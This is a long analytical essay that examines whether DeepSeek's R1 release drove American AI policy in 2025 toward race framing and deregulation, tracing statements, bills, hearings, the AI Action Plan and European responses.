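The most famous phrase came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, in a post quoted by CJR, a magazine about journalism. He had been warning since at least the summer of 2024 that regulation would hold America back while China advanced, so R1 only gave him a new example. He also agreed with Trump that DeepSeek's savings were good news, although the Sputnik comparison suggests a threat.

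Trump responded on 27 January, at a retreat for House Republicans near Miami. He called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries" and told them to be "laser-focused on competing to win", according to The Hill's *Trump*. He also said it could be "very much a positive development", because companies might no longer have to spend billions. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had a different emphasis at the same event. He attacked China over AI, according to the headline of Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025).

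Trump's position had changed little. He had told Andreessen in 2024 that "if we don't win, then China wins", and at the Stargate launch he had called China a competitor. In Miami he named a Chinese company and praised its low price, which is modest evidence that R1 made his language more specific.

Meyer also wrote that the administration "appears to have been blindsided" by DeepSeek. If so, officials are very unlikely to have written Trump's AI order of 23 January in response to DeepSeek's earlier model, V3. But this was a reporter's impression from outside the administration, and an adviser could have been following DeepSeek even if the president was not.

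David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, linked R1 to regulation most directly. He posted that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive" and that Trump had been right to rescind the Biden AI order, which he said had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Transformer).

Trump had revoked the Biden AI order a week before, so R1's fame can only have helped Sacks defend a decision already made. His argument was also weak, because American companies had stayed at the frontier throughout the almost fifteen months the order was in force. R1 showed that DeepSeek had nearly caught up, but not that safety reporting had slowed anyone down. Meyer added that China had recently adopted extensive safety rules for its own AI companies, which undercuts the idea that only American companies were regulated.

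Sacks's remark therefore fits the pretext explanation well. It could still have had an effect if it persuaded people who had doubts about the repeal. A senator who thought Biden's reporting rules were harmless in January 2024 might have been less willing to restore them after a week of headlines about a Chinese rival.

Sam Altman had the most obvious reason of any executive to worry, since DeepSeek was giving away a model close to the one OpenAI charged for. He called R1 an "impressive model", according to Economy Middle East's *China’s DeepSeek AI should be a “wakeup call” to U.S. industries*. This was ordinary praise for a competitor and had nothing to do with regulation, so it doesn't help explain why he had stopped asking for licences by May. He had been citing China to American officials since 2017, so he was already thinking about a race before R1.

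Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded at greater length with an essay on DeepSeek and export controls. *Echoes of Power* (2025) summarises his argument that the controls were crucial to keep the United States and its allies in the lead and to avoid giving the Chinese Communist Party technological advantages. He had taken much the same position in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024.

R1 was awkward for Amodei because many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Meyer it was too early to tell, since the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect. Amodei could therefore keep his view without ignoring R1, but he had to defend the controls against what seemed to be evidence of their failure.

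Executives at companies that work for the military used stronger language. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI called DeepSeek a wake-up call for America, days after his newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI war". *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) quotes Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, telling Wall Street analysts on a February call that "we are at war with China" and in "an AI arms race". Palantir's chief executive had been making similar arguments for years. Both companies had large Pentagon contracts, and the analysts on Sankar's call advise investors on whether to buy Palantir's shares.

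### Who changed their mind?

None of the prominent speakers above clearly began describing AI as a race only after 24 January, or gave up supporting regulation and named DeepSeek as the reason. Either change would be much better evidence that DeepSeek was a cause than these speakers provide.

Platformer described DeepSeek as "a kind of Rorschach test" because it seemed to confirm what many prominent people in AI already believed. Sceptics who thought AI companies would never earn back their costs took it as proof of waste. People who wanted America to build AGI first took it as a warning to move faster. Safety researchers had long feared that talk of a race would lead companies to take more risks, and for them DeepSeek was "the nightmare that they have been waiting for".

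Connor Leahy, who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argued in The Spectator that R1 showed how quickly any American advance would reach other countries, including rogue states. An AI "lead" would therefore be a "fleeting illusion" unless governments restricted research on the most powerful systems. He wanted a worldwide ban on developing dangerous AGI. Sacks and Leahy drew opposite conclusions about regulation from R1, so it did not push everyone who took it seriously towards deregulation.

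Platformer's observation is a columnist's impression from the first few days, and it is about people who followed AI for a living, whose opinions were the most settled. A member of Congress who had hardly thought about Chinese AI before January would be more likely to be swayed, but less likely to have left a record of an earlier view. Even in high office, few people still needed persuading that America had to beat China. Biden's senior officials had already made this their priority, according to the Axios interviews that Transformer cites.

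Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told CJR that before DeepSeek she had "held the stereotype" that China's best students and researchers tended to end up in the United States. DeepSeek reminded her that China still had plenty of talent. Zhou already knew the subject well, so if R1 changed her estimate of China's abilities, it presumably changed the estimates of many people who knew less. She said people could debate whether DeepSeek was a political threat, but she warned against treating every Chinese company as part of a contest with America, and she didn't conclude that the United States should panic or drop its rules.

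Investors too quickly changed their expectations, at great expense, but mainly about how much companies would spend on chips. That change has no obvious implication for safety testing.

The strongest candidate for a change of mind about regulation is *The dangerous AI nonsense that trump and Biden fell for*, a New York Times essay reprinted in Australia. It argued that "the real lesson of DeepSeek" was that America's approach to AI safety and regulation had been "largely nonsense". The essay would count as a conversion only if its author had supported that approach before January. Its argument also differs from Sacks's. It said that AI could not be contained, certainly not by restricting chips, so it criticised the policies meant to keep China behind as well as the safety rules.

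Several observers expected R1 to strengthen talk of an AI race. Platformer predicted that DeepSeek's success would lead more people to see AI as an arms race against China, and that companies would build AI less safely as a result. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, expected more federal support for AI research and infrastructure. Ben Ansell, a political scientist at Oxford, thought technology billionaires would use DeepSeek to persuade Trump that the matter was "existential" for the United States. In Ansell's account, R1 would help people who already wanted more investment make their case. That would make DeepSeek a contributing cause even if no prominent speaker changed their mind.

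### What the counts measured

Most of the many early figures on the reaction to DeepSeek measured how much attention it received. Parkin (2025), in *Media Insights*, counted news stories for Agility PR Solutions, which sells media monitoring. Electronic Specifier's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT with 50x Google trends* reported search scores compiled by the financial news site Finbold. *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* (2025) used software to sort comments by topic and rate how positive they were.

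| Source | Material | Main result | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkin | News mentions of DeepSeek, 21–27 January 2025 | About 70,000 worldwide, nearly 20,000 of them in the US | Attention, with an informal reading of themes |
| Electronic Specifier | Google searches for DeepSeek in the week to 27 January | A fiftyfold rise worldwide; above ChatGPT in the US | Attention |
| Huynh and colleagues | Bluesky posts containing "deepseek" or "deep seek", 1 January to 1 March 2025 | A small rise after 20 January in groups close to AI; a large one from 27 January | Attention |
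| *Analyzing User Perceptions* | 10,733 Reddit entries about ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Seven topics, several of them about developing and using models | Topics and sentiment |

None of these sources measured how often American news presented AI as a race before and after R1. They also can't separate DeepSeek's effect on that framing from the inauguration's. Counts of the word "DeepSeek" exclude most inauguration coverage, so they clearly show that DeepSeek got its own burst of attention, but not whether other stories about AI changed at the same time.

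Parkin came closest to measuring framing. He identified five main themes in the coverage: disruption of the AI industry, technical efficiency, the stock market, open-source AI, and DeepSeek's own problems, such as outages and security. A race between countries was not among them, which suggests that cheap AI was at least as prominent a story in the first week. He did find race framing when he compared American and Chinese coverage. American reports often treated DeepSeek as a threat to US technological leadership, and several used the phrase "Sputnik moment", while Chinese reports tended to express pride. But he didn't report what share of articles covered each theme or compare the coverage with an earlier period, so his findings can't show that race framing increased.

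He placed more than 63,000 of the 70,000 mentions on Sunday 26 January, which is hard to believe because the market didn't fall until Monday. The same article mentions a stock-market decline for OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares. His totals may be the right order of magnitude, but the daily figures aren't reliable enough to date a change in coverage.

The Bluesky study dated the reaction much more carefully. To estimate how many people had heard about DeepSeek from outside their own networks, Huynh and colleagues looked at users who followed nobody currently posting about it. On 27 January, such users in the political science group began posting about DeepSeek at about 110 times the usual rate, and those in the economics group at about 342 times. Most of them had presumably seen the news somewhere else. Over the two months, however, only 4.0% of the political scientists and 5.1%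 of the economists posted about DeepSeek at all, compared with 21.1% of a general AI group.

Huynh and colleagues also compared activists for and against AI. Outside news drew in both groups at almost the same rate on 27 January, but the pro-AI group's interest reached a higher peak a day and a half later and then faded more slowly. Perhaps the pro-AI activists found the story more useful. But their group had only 349 members, about 70 of whom posted about DeepSeek, and the study did not examine whether they were discussing China, prices or how to install the model.

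DeepSeek had the highest weekly peak in posts of any AI model that the study followed from January 2025 to August 2026. Posts about it then fell to a low level and stayed there. Race framing was still strong in Congress in May, so although R1 could have helped start it, something other than continued talk about DeepSeek must have kept it going.

Search data are also limited, because Google Trends scores interest relative to other searches rather than counting how many people searched. The peak score is 100, so a fiftyfold rise means that DeepSeek went from about 2 to 100. According to AlbaniaTech's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT with 50x Google Trends surge in a week*, no Western country was among the ten with the highest relative interest on 27 January. Finbold tracked searches for the company's name, but searches for the phrase "AI race" would be better evidence of framing, especially if they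 jumped on 21 or 27 January.

Search Engine Journal reported that DeepSeek ranked sixth on Google's global list of trending searches for 2025. Google says it ranks terms by how much searches for them grew from the year before, not by total searches, which favours a company few people had heard of in 2024. The American list differed, with the activist Charlie Kirk at the top.

On Reddit, one of the topics grouped "deepseek" and "china" with "free", "open" and "source". Comments containing those words could be about a contest between countries or a free program from China, and the software was not designed to distinguish the two.

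Work on framing has mostly relied on close reading. CJR judged in March that much of the coverage had viewed DeepSeek "through a geopolitical lens", as Andreessen had. Monash Lens' *DeepSeek's AI*, a commentary by a media scholar, warned that metaphors in news about new technology can make people more afraid than the evidence warrants. Neither counted articles. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which analyses the language of AI executives, describes a longer shift in which talk of rapid innovation and geopolitical competition soon eclipsed the safety debate that followed ChatGPT. Vice President Vance said at the Paris summit in February that he had come to discuss opportunity rather than safety, and the paper treats his speech as the epitome of that shift.

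News coverage may have changed less than what politicians said. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares how news in different parts of the world tells stories about AI, and finds that North American news emphasises caution more than innovation or collaboration. A comparison between regions can't show that coverage changed in one particular week in January. But if the pattern held through 2025, many American journalists kept writing about AI's dangers while officials talked about winning the AI race.

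## Where does DeepSeek appear in the policy decisions of 2025?

From late January 2025, American politicians and companies brought up DeepSeek in bills, letters, hearings and policy papers. A mention alone is weak evidence that DeepSeek changed anyone's position, so it is more useful to ask what each of them used the example to argue for, and whether they already wanted the same thing in 2024.

### The first bill and the first letters

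On 29 January, two days after Nvidia's record loss, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The bill would forbid Americans to import Chinese AI technology, export their own to China, or do AI research with Chinese universities and companies. It would also bar them from investing in Chinese AI companies that help the military, build surveillance tools or take part in human rights abuses. A company that broke the research ban could be fined up to $100 million and lose its federal contracts. Individuals who violated the act could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to the Latin Times.

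The bill does not name DeepSeek, but Hawley used DeepSeek to promote it. His press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), presented the bill as following the arrival of a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model" that had sent technology stocks plummeting. The same day, he asked on X why the country let companies like Microsoft help China develop "DeepSeek and other AI".

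Some of the text of Senator Hawley's bill may be older than R1, since the nine days between R1's release and the bill's introduction is not long to draft a new chapter of the federal criminal code. But *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025), from the law firm Covington's Inside Global Tech, reports that the bill had no cosponsors and no House companion, which suggests a quick reaction more than a long campaign. R1 best explains why Hawley introduced it that week.

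David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 proved Trump right to repeal the Biden AI order. Hawley drew a very different conclusion from R1 and wanted new criminal penalties for American companies and researchers. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, objected that his bill could stifle innovation and damage the American lead it was supposed to protect.

Also on 29 January, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the White House asking it to consider banning federal purchases of AI systems based on Chinese models "such as DeepSeek". In a letter on 3 February, Hawley and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren urged Trump's nominee for commerce secretary to "update and enforce our export controls" in response to DeepSeek. Bochen Han of the South China Morning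 Post wrote that Congress was "reacting quickly" with proposals to separate American AI development from China's.

The purchasing ban was a direct response to DeepSeek. The chip controls had been in force since 2022, so Warren and Hawley were asking for more of an existing policy. As Inside Global Tech describes them, neither letter included a request for lighter rules on American developers.

### OpenAI's submission

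In January, Trump ordered an action plan on AI, and his science office invited public comment. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 responses in April. OpenAI's response, sent on 13 March, is the clearest example of a company using DeepSeek to argue for policies it already wanted (OpenAI, 2025).

Transformer found that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission, including in every policy proposal. DeepSeek has a narrower role in the document. OpenAI wrote that R1 was noteworthy "not because of its capabilities", which were at best on par with several American models, but as "a gauge of the state of this competition". It concluded that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". OpenAI also called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and compared it to Huawei. Because DeepSeek is a competitor, those labels need better evidence than OpenAI's own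 claims.

OpenAI claimed that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" because American states can enforce their AI laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It asked the federal government to protect companies from state rules on the security of the most powerful models, citing California's SB 1047 as an example. In return, companies would share information about risks on a "purely voluntary" basis. OpenAI didn't explain how R1 was evidence that any state law had slowed an American developer, and SB 1047 could hardly have done so, since California's governor had vetoed it.

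In the same letter, OpenAI said its proposals were "either derived from, or in the case of copyright represent updates to" its Economic Blueprint, which it first published in January, before R1 became news. The letter links to an edition revised in February, so OpenAI may have adjusted some details after R1.

Copyright was the exception, where DeepSeek mattered more. OpenAI wanted the government to defend its right to train models on copyrighted material. It called this "even more critical" after "recent events in the PRC", and cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was "far from guaranteed". If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones couldn't, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". R1 therefore probably strengthened this request, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to want free use of other people's work even without DeepSeek.

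Anthropic also raised concerns about R1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. That request is as much about risk as about the AI race.

### The House hearing on DeepSeek

On 8 April a House science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive" (*Transcript: House Hearing on DeepSeek*, Hendrix and Lennett, 2025). Congress would not have held it without R1, but most speakers recommended things that would have made sense a year earlier.

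Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the full science committee, called DeepSeek "a significant wake-up call". He proposed fewer government barriers, lower taxes and cheaper energy, and cited the Trump AI order and Stargate as progress. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the subcommittee, warned against "burdensome regulations" while China raced ahead. He also promoted a bill to give researchers public computing power, which he and others were reintroducing.

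Democrats used the same example against Trump. Zoe Lofgren said R1 had woken many Americans up, but that the committee had already understood the threat to American leadership in the previous Congress. She mainly objected to the administration firing government scientists and cutting research grants. Haley Stevens agreed, and told a group of teenagers in the audience that the Chinese Communist Party had developed DeepSeek, though a hedge fund had paid for it.

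The four expert witnesses also disagreed about what to do:

| Witness | What DeepSeek showed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Thierer, R Street Institute | China had caught up with stunning speed | Support open models and stop the states from regulating AI |
| Gregory Allen, CSIS | China had progressed steadily for years, and chip controls were holding DeepSeek back | Give the agency that enforces the controls more staff and money |
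| Julia Stoyanovich, New York University | Americans' data could end up under Chinese jurisdiction | Pay for open research and pass strong data protection |
| Tim Fist, Institute for Progress | Washington had relied on DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do | Set up a federal team to test Chinese models, and fund research on AI security |

Thierer said that R1 had changed how he judged China, which is real evidence of its effect on an informed person. Ten months earlier he had told another committee that American developers were "firmly in the driver's seat". Now he said that his "worst fears" had come true. But he had opposed the Biden AI order long before R1, and R1 gave him no reason to reconsider.

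R1 also gave people new reasons to talk about risk, though mostly as grounds for distrusting Chinese models. Obernolte cited an evaluation in which DeepSeek's model was the worst of those tested at withholding information about biological weapons. Fist warned that a hidden flaw could make an AI agent write insecure code while working inside an American organisation. He thought the AI Safety Institute could house his proposed testing team, which would have given more work to a body Biden had created.

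### The China committee's report

That spring Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's committee published a report on DeepSeek. Its main findings, as summarised in Freshfields' *AI on the Hill* (2025), were that DeepSeek sends American users' data to China, alters answers on subjects sensitive to Beijing, and creates security risks. The report also examined how China gets around the chip controls.

The committee recommended more money for the agency that enforces those controls, broader definitions of what they cover, and a requirement that chipmakers track who ends up with their products. It repeated the proposal for a federal purchasing ban. It also wanted security agencies to prepare for "strategic surprises" from advanced AI, and treated DeepSeek's rapid emergence as a warning that one could happen. The investigation began with DeepSeek, but the committee mostly recommended expanding a chip policy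 that was already two and a half years old.

DeepSeek was less prominent in Congress after that. Even if R1 had helped to make the race urgent, lawmakers could now argue for it without citing DeepSeek. When Ted Cruz announced his Senate hearing on 8 May, he argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and he did not mention DeepSeek in his opening statement. The China committee later held a hearing on whether safety rules would slow America down. In the exchanges quoted in Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, one member called AI "the new Cold War" and "the Manhattan Project of our generation", and nobody mentioned DeepSeek.

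### Nvidia's H20

In April the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. In mid-July it said it would let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell advanced chips there again.

DeepSeek certainly created pressure to act. Warren and Hawley had asked for tighter controls in February and named DeepSeek as the reason. In March, OpenAI suggested extending the controls to chips used for running models on a large scale and for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced R1. The H20 was well suited to running finished models, so R1 made the chip look more important than it had in 2023.

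But officials had been closing gaps in the controls for years. Biden's administration had restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, in December 2024. Allen told the House hearing that the administration had signalled the move in July, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. Restricting the H20 could easily have been the next step even if R1 had never appeared. R1 may have brought the decision forward, but the evidence is circumstantial.

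The reversal weakens the case that alarm about DeepSeek was driving chip policy by the summer. It fits the views of Sacks, who preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to pushing China into making its own. Nvidia, which called export controls "misguided", also had a lot of money at stake. Supporters and opponents of the controls both said they wanted to beat China, so race framing can't explain why the supporters won in April and the opponents in July.

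### The moratorium on state AI laws

On 22 May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. That provision did not become law. Of all the proposals in 2025, it would have done the most to reduce safety rules for the sake of the AI race.

The idea of preemption, which means federal law overriding state law, was older than R1. Obernolte, who had led the bipartisan House task force on AI, told the April hearing that the task force's December 2024 report had devoted a chapter to it. He agreed with Thierer about the danger of too many state laws, but said "we can't preempt something with nothing" and wanted Congress to write federal rules as well.

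The number of state bills provides another explanation for the timing. OpenAI counted 781 in March, and by 8 April Thierer put the total at 958, including a few federal bills. Companies that disliked state regulation would have had good reason to go to Congress that spring even without news from China.

Opponents of state AI laws cited competition with China, and DeepSeek was one of their examples, but their argument didn't depend on it. Thierer told the hearing that small American companies would struggle to compete with "things like DeepSeek" if they had to follow many sets of rules. The American Edge Project, a campaign group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that uncoordinated state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", according to Transformer. At another hearing, on 21 May, Thierer warned that American developers would be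 squeezed between European and state rules, according to the R Street Institute.

The race argument was not enough to pass the moratorium. Many members of Congress wanted to beat China but didn't agree to block state AI laws for that purpose. R1 might have gained the moratorium some votes in the House, but nobody has shown that it did. In December, Trump returned to the subject with an executive order on a national framework for AI.

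### How the race argument works

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the reasoning behind such proposals the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". People who hold this view believe that a country must reach the most advanced AI first and can then use its lead to set the rules. They think the country should remove safety rules for now and accept the risks, because the rules slow developers down.

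He thinks the argument is persuasive because it presents ordinary policy choices as questions of national survival. Legislators can normally ask whether a particular test is worth the burden it imposes. Once they believe the alternative is losing to China, any burden seems too great, and leniency becomes "the only patriotic option".

Abiri then argues that the sacrifice would be worthwhile only if the lead gained from deregulation lasted, the rules slowed companies down a good deal, and getting ahead made the country safer than the rules did. He disputes all three conditions. On the first, he writes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. If rivals can catch up that fast, a few months of extra speed bring very little advantage.

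R1 is an awkward example for people who want deregulation. Sacks and OpenAI cited it as evidence that America couldn't risk slowing down. But R1 also showed that a company with restricted chips could come close to the American frontier within months, so a lead gained by dropping safety rules might not last either. A narrow lead makes every month more valuable only if something decisive happens while the lead lasts, such as one country reaching AGI first, and several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, considered the expectation of imminent AGI harmful and thought events had already disproved it, according to Transformer.

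Abiri dates the rise of this argument to 2022, and some of his examples are older. At a Senate hearing in 2023, a technology trade group warned that too much regulation would hand an advantage to "authoritarian nations". His history therefore leaves R1 only a small role. But it shows when people began making the argument, not when policymakers began to accept it, and Biden still signed his AI order in the same year as that hearing. R1 could have helped an old argument succeed, although the argument didn't always succeed, as the defeat of the moratorium shows.

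### The AI Action Plan

Trump presented the AI Action Plan on 23 July at an event called "Winning the AI Race". The plan begins with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Its three parts contain more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. According to Transformer, these include removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data-centre projects, discouraging state AI regulation, and getting the government, especially the Defense Department, to buy AI faster.

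Most of this has a clear source that predates R1's fame. Trump's AI order had already required officials to find and remove obstructive rules. Biden and Trump had both promoted data centres in January, and OpenAI had published its Blueprint.

The passage on open models recommends that the government "create a supportive environment" for models that anyone can download and modify, because they "could become global standards" in business and research and therefore have "geostrategic value". It also calls for America to have leading open models "founded on American values". The passage doesn't mention DeepSeek or China, but DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, was the most famous open model in the world at the time.

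Observers disagreed about the significance of this passage. Takshashila Institution's *Open Source AI Becomes a Strategic Priority* (2025), from an Indian think tank, quoted it under the heading "The Real DeepSeek Effect". Interconnects' *The White House’s plan for open models* equated the passage's reasoning with the motivation for the American DeepSeek Project, an effort to build open American models to compete with Chinese ones. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the support for open models a surprise. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) also called it a surprise, because some officials worried that China was already benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

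R1 could have pushed the administration toward restricting open models, since an official alarmed by a strong Chinese model might have wanted to restrict American ones. The administration chose openness instead, which supporters of open models had been asking for anyway. In December 2024, the House task force had seen little reason to restrict them. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, told the White House that open models were good for the economy and that the government should prefer them.

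The plan's reasoning about open models seems new. Before R1, the task force had considered whether they were too dangerous to release. The plan instead treats them as something America must lead in so that the world doesn't build on someone else's. Babin and Obernolte had made this argument in April and named DeepSeek as the threat. Babin feared that it "could become the foundation for global AI applications", a concern close to the plan's point about the "geostrategic value" of open models.

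Two smaller parts of the plan also look like reactions to R1. One is for the government to check models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, a problem members of Congress had raised about DeepSeek. The other is for intelligence agencies to monitor what leading Chinese AI developers can do, much as Fist and the China committee had proposed. Such monitoring would have been sensible in 2024, but R1 had since shown that some people had misjudged how far behind China was.

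The Cipher Brief's *Global AI Leadership Requires More than the Best Models* also links DeepSeek to Trump's July order on exporting American AI, noting that the order and the AI Action Plan both came six months after R1. Timing alone is weak evidence of influence, since Trump had set the plan's deadline before R1 became famous.

### What the drafters have said

Dean Ball, who wrote most of the AI Action Plan as an adviser in the White House science office, has given the fullest account of how it was written. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview from shortly after he left, he recalled that the office got the job on the second or third day of the administration. By late April the draft was about 75% the same as the published version. He had done most of the research behind it before joining the White House, and he found some of the public comments extremely useful,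 particularly those on electricity for data centres.

This fits Kingdon's theory that advocates have their proposals ready before an opportunity arises. Ball said that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas and that "you have to come in with ideas fully baked". But he joined in the spring, so "before I joined" includes several weeks when much of the AI policy world was talking about R1. His account shows that he brought his ideas with him, but he could have formed some of them after 20 January.

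Ball also had reasons to describe the plan's origins this way. He told Lawfare that the White House had recruited him largely to lead the drafting, and a plan built on years of his own thinking reflects better on him than one written in response to a scare. Any official might also prefer not to credit a Chinese company with shaping American strategy.

Sacks had a reason to play up R1 when he cited it in January, because a Chinese rival made the repeal of the Biden AI order look wise. He didn't claim that R1 had changed his mind. He later defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". R1 makes that goal easier to understand, since a free Chinese model might displace American ones. The goal also suits American companies that want to sell more abroad, including some in which Sacks had invested.

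Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI supports the same strategy for a reason unrelated to DeepSeek. If nobody is about to build AGI, it matters more whose technology the world uses. Michael Kratsios, whose office produced the plan, came from Scale AI, another early source of warnings about China. Sacks, Krishnan and Ball do not say in any of their statements that they changed their minds, about open models or anything else.

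### Influence without a name

Whether a policy document mentions DeepSeek is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek influenced it. Officials might write a whole plan with R1 in mind and never name it, and Hawley cited DeepSeek to promote a bill whose text leaves the company out. A mention can also overstate DeepSeek's influence, since OpenAI named the company in support of proposals that OpenAI itself traced to an earlier paper.

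If mentioning DeepSeek and not mentioning it both count as evidence of its influence, no document could count against that influence. A fairer test is whether a policy contains something that policymakers had no good reason to want before R1. The AI Action Plan's open-model passage does reasonably well on this test, because its argument about global standards addresses a problem that R1 made obvious. The plan's attack on regulation fails the test, since Trump's party had promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order. A version of the open-model passage from before 27 January 2025 would show that R1 wasn't needed for it.

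The table sorts the year's main measures by this test.

| Measure | How DeepSeek came up | Older than R1? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed ban on federal purchases | Named as the target | No sign of it | Began with DeepSeek |
| Hawley's bill | In his publicity only | Partly; chip controls date from 2022 | Began with DeepSeek |
| April hearing and China committee report | The subject of both | The inquiries no, most of the remedies yes | Began with DeepSeek |
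| H20 restriction | In lawmakers' calls for tighter controls | Yes, as the next step in an existing policy | Perhaps hastened |
| OpenAI's copyright request | Named as a reason for urgency | Yes, in an earlier form | Strengthened |
| Action Plan on open models | Not named in the passage | The aim yes, the main reason probably not | Strengthened |
| Action Plan on monitoring and testing Chinese models | In similar proposals that spring | Unclear | Probably hastened |
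| OpenAI's request for relief from state laws | Named as a gauge of the race | Yes | Illustration |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Cited by some supporters | Yes | Illustration |
| Action Plan on removing regulation | In Sacks's defence of the earlier repeal | Yes | Illustration |

Hawley's bill is the least certain fit for the first group, because he may have drafted parts of it before DeepSeek's release. The H20 restriction could belong in the third group if the Commerce Department was going to act that spring anyway.

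Moving either of them to another group wouldn't change the main pattern. The measures that began with DeepSeek all investigate Chinese AI or try to keep it out of the United States, and several had support from both parties. None of them removes a safety rule from an American company. The proposals that would do that are all in the last group, whose supporters already wanted the policy before they used DeepSeek as an example.

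## Did other countries and later Chinese models show the same pattern?

Other governments did not change leadership the week of the DeepSeek news, so their reactions help separate its effect from that of American politics. Chinese companies also kept releasing strong models after R1, and the reactions to those models show whether any good Chinese model could cause such alarm.

### Britain and the EU

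European governments also talked less about AI's dangers in early 2025, but they often talked instead about AI as a source of investment, jobs and better public services. Unlike race framing, that doesn't require an opponent.

Britain's Labour government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1 and Trump took office. In July 2024, before the American election, ministers had asked the technology investor Matt Clifford to write it. He recommended more computing power, better access to public data and wider use of AI in government. Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so the plan was a clear change of emphasis that neither R1 nor Trump's return can explain.

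Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, days after an international AI summit in Paris. By then, either R1 or Trump could have influenced the decision. But ministers still described the institute's work in terms of risk, saying it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Britain also had reasons to please Washington that week. Trump had just decided to tax imported steel, and the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* describes Britain as trying to stay on good terms with him.

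In the EU, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, supplied the main argument for lighter rules in September 2024. His report for the European Commission framed advanced technology as a race in which Europe was falling behind both the United States and China, and partly blamed regulation. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw its AI liability proposal, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, because it saw no likely agreement. The announcement came after R1's release, but Draghi's argument was already five months old.

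The responses that clearly began with DeepSeek targeted a Chinese product and left the rules for domestic developers unchanged, as did the American measures that began with DeepSeek. Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems on security grounds, and Britain warned users about their data, according to headlines in Insurance Journal.

Europe was still loosening its AI rules long after the alarm over DeepSeek. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the European Parliament agreed in May 2026 to weaken and delay parts of the EU's AI Act. The National Law Review (2026) reported that the changes took effect in July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

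### The Paris summit

The French had planned in 2024 to replace "safety" with "action" in the title of the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. The change can look like a response to DeepSeek because the summit opened two weeks after the market fall. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, wrote in July 2024 that France had already given less priority to misuse and loss of control in order to promote openness and innovation. Two days later, Axios used the summit's future slogan in a headline, *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024).

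That expert was Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) quotes her later explanation that a focus on safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks". She also wanted to show that governments were "not just meeting to meet" after two earlier summits. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*, more than 800 people took part in preparatory groups that met regularly from the summer of 2024. They worked on five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Only trust in AI directly continued the earlier discussions of safety.

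France saw its rival mainly as the American technology industry. Bouverot had co-chaired a government commission that largely dismissed the gravest risks as hype and suspected that rules based on those risks would protect the leading companies. According to Pouget, the commission even saw an American reporting rule for cloud computing as an attempt to slow foreign developers. For people with these worries, R1 was partly good news. Neuillé, writing five days before the summit, mentioned DeepSeek only once, to suggest that the panic might increase interest in cheap open models and so help Mistral, France's leading AI developer.

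Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He spoke for about fifteen minutes and did not name DeepSeek or China.

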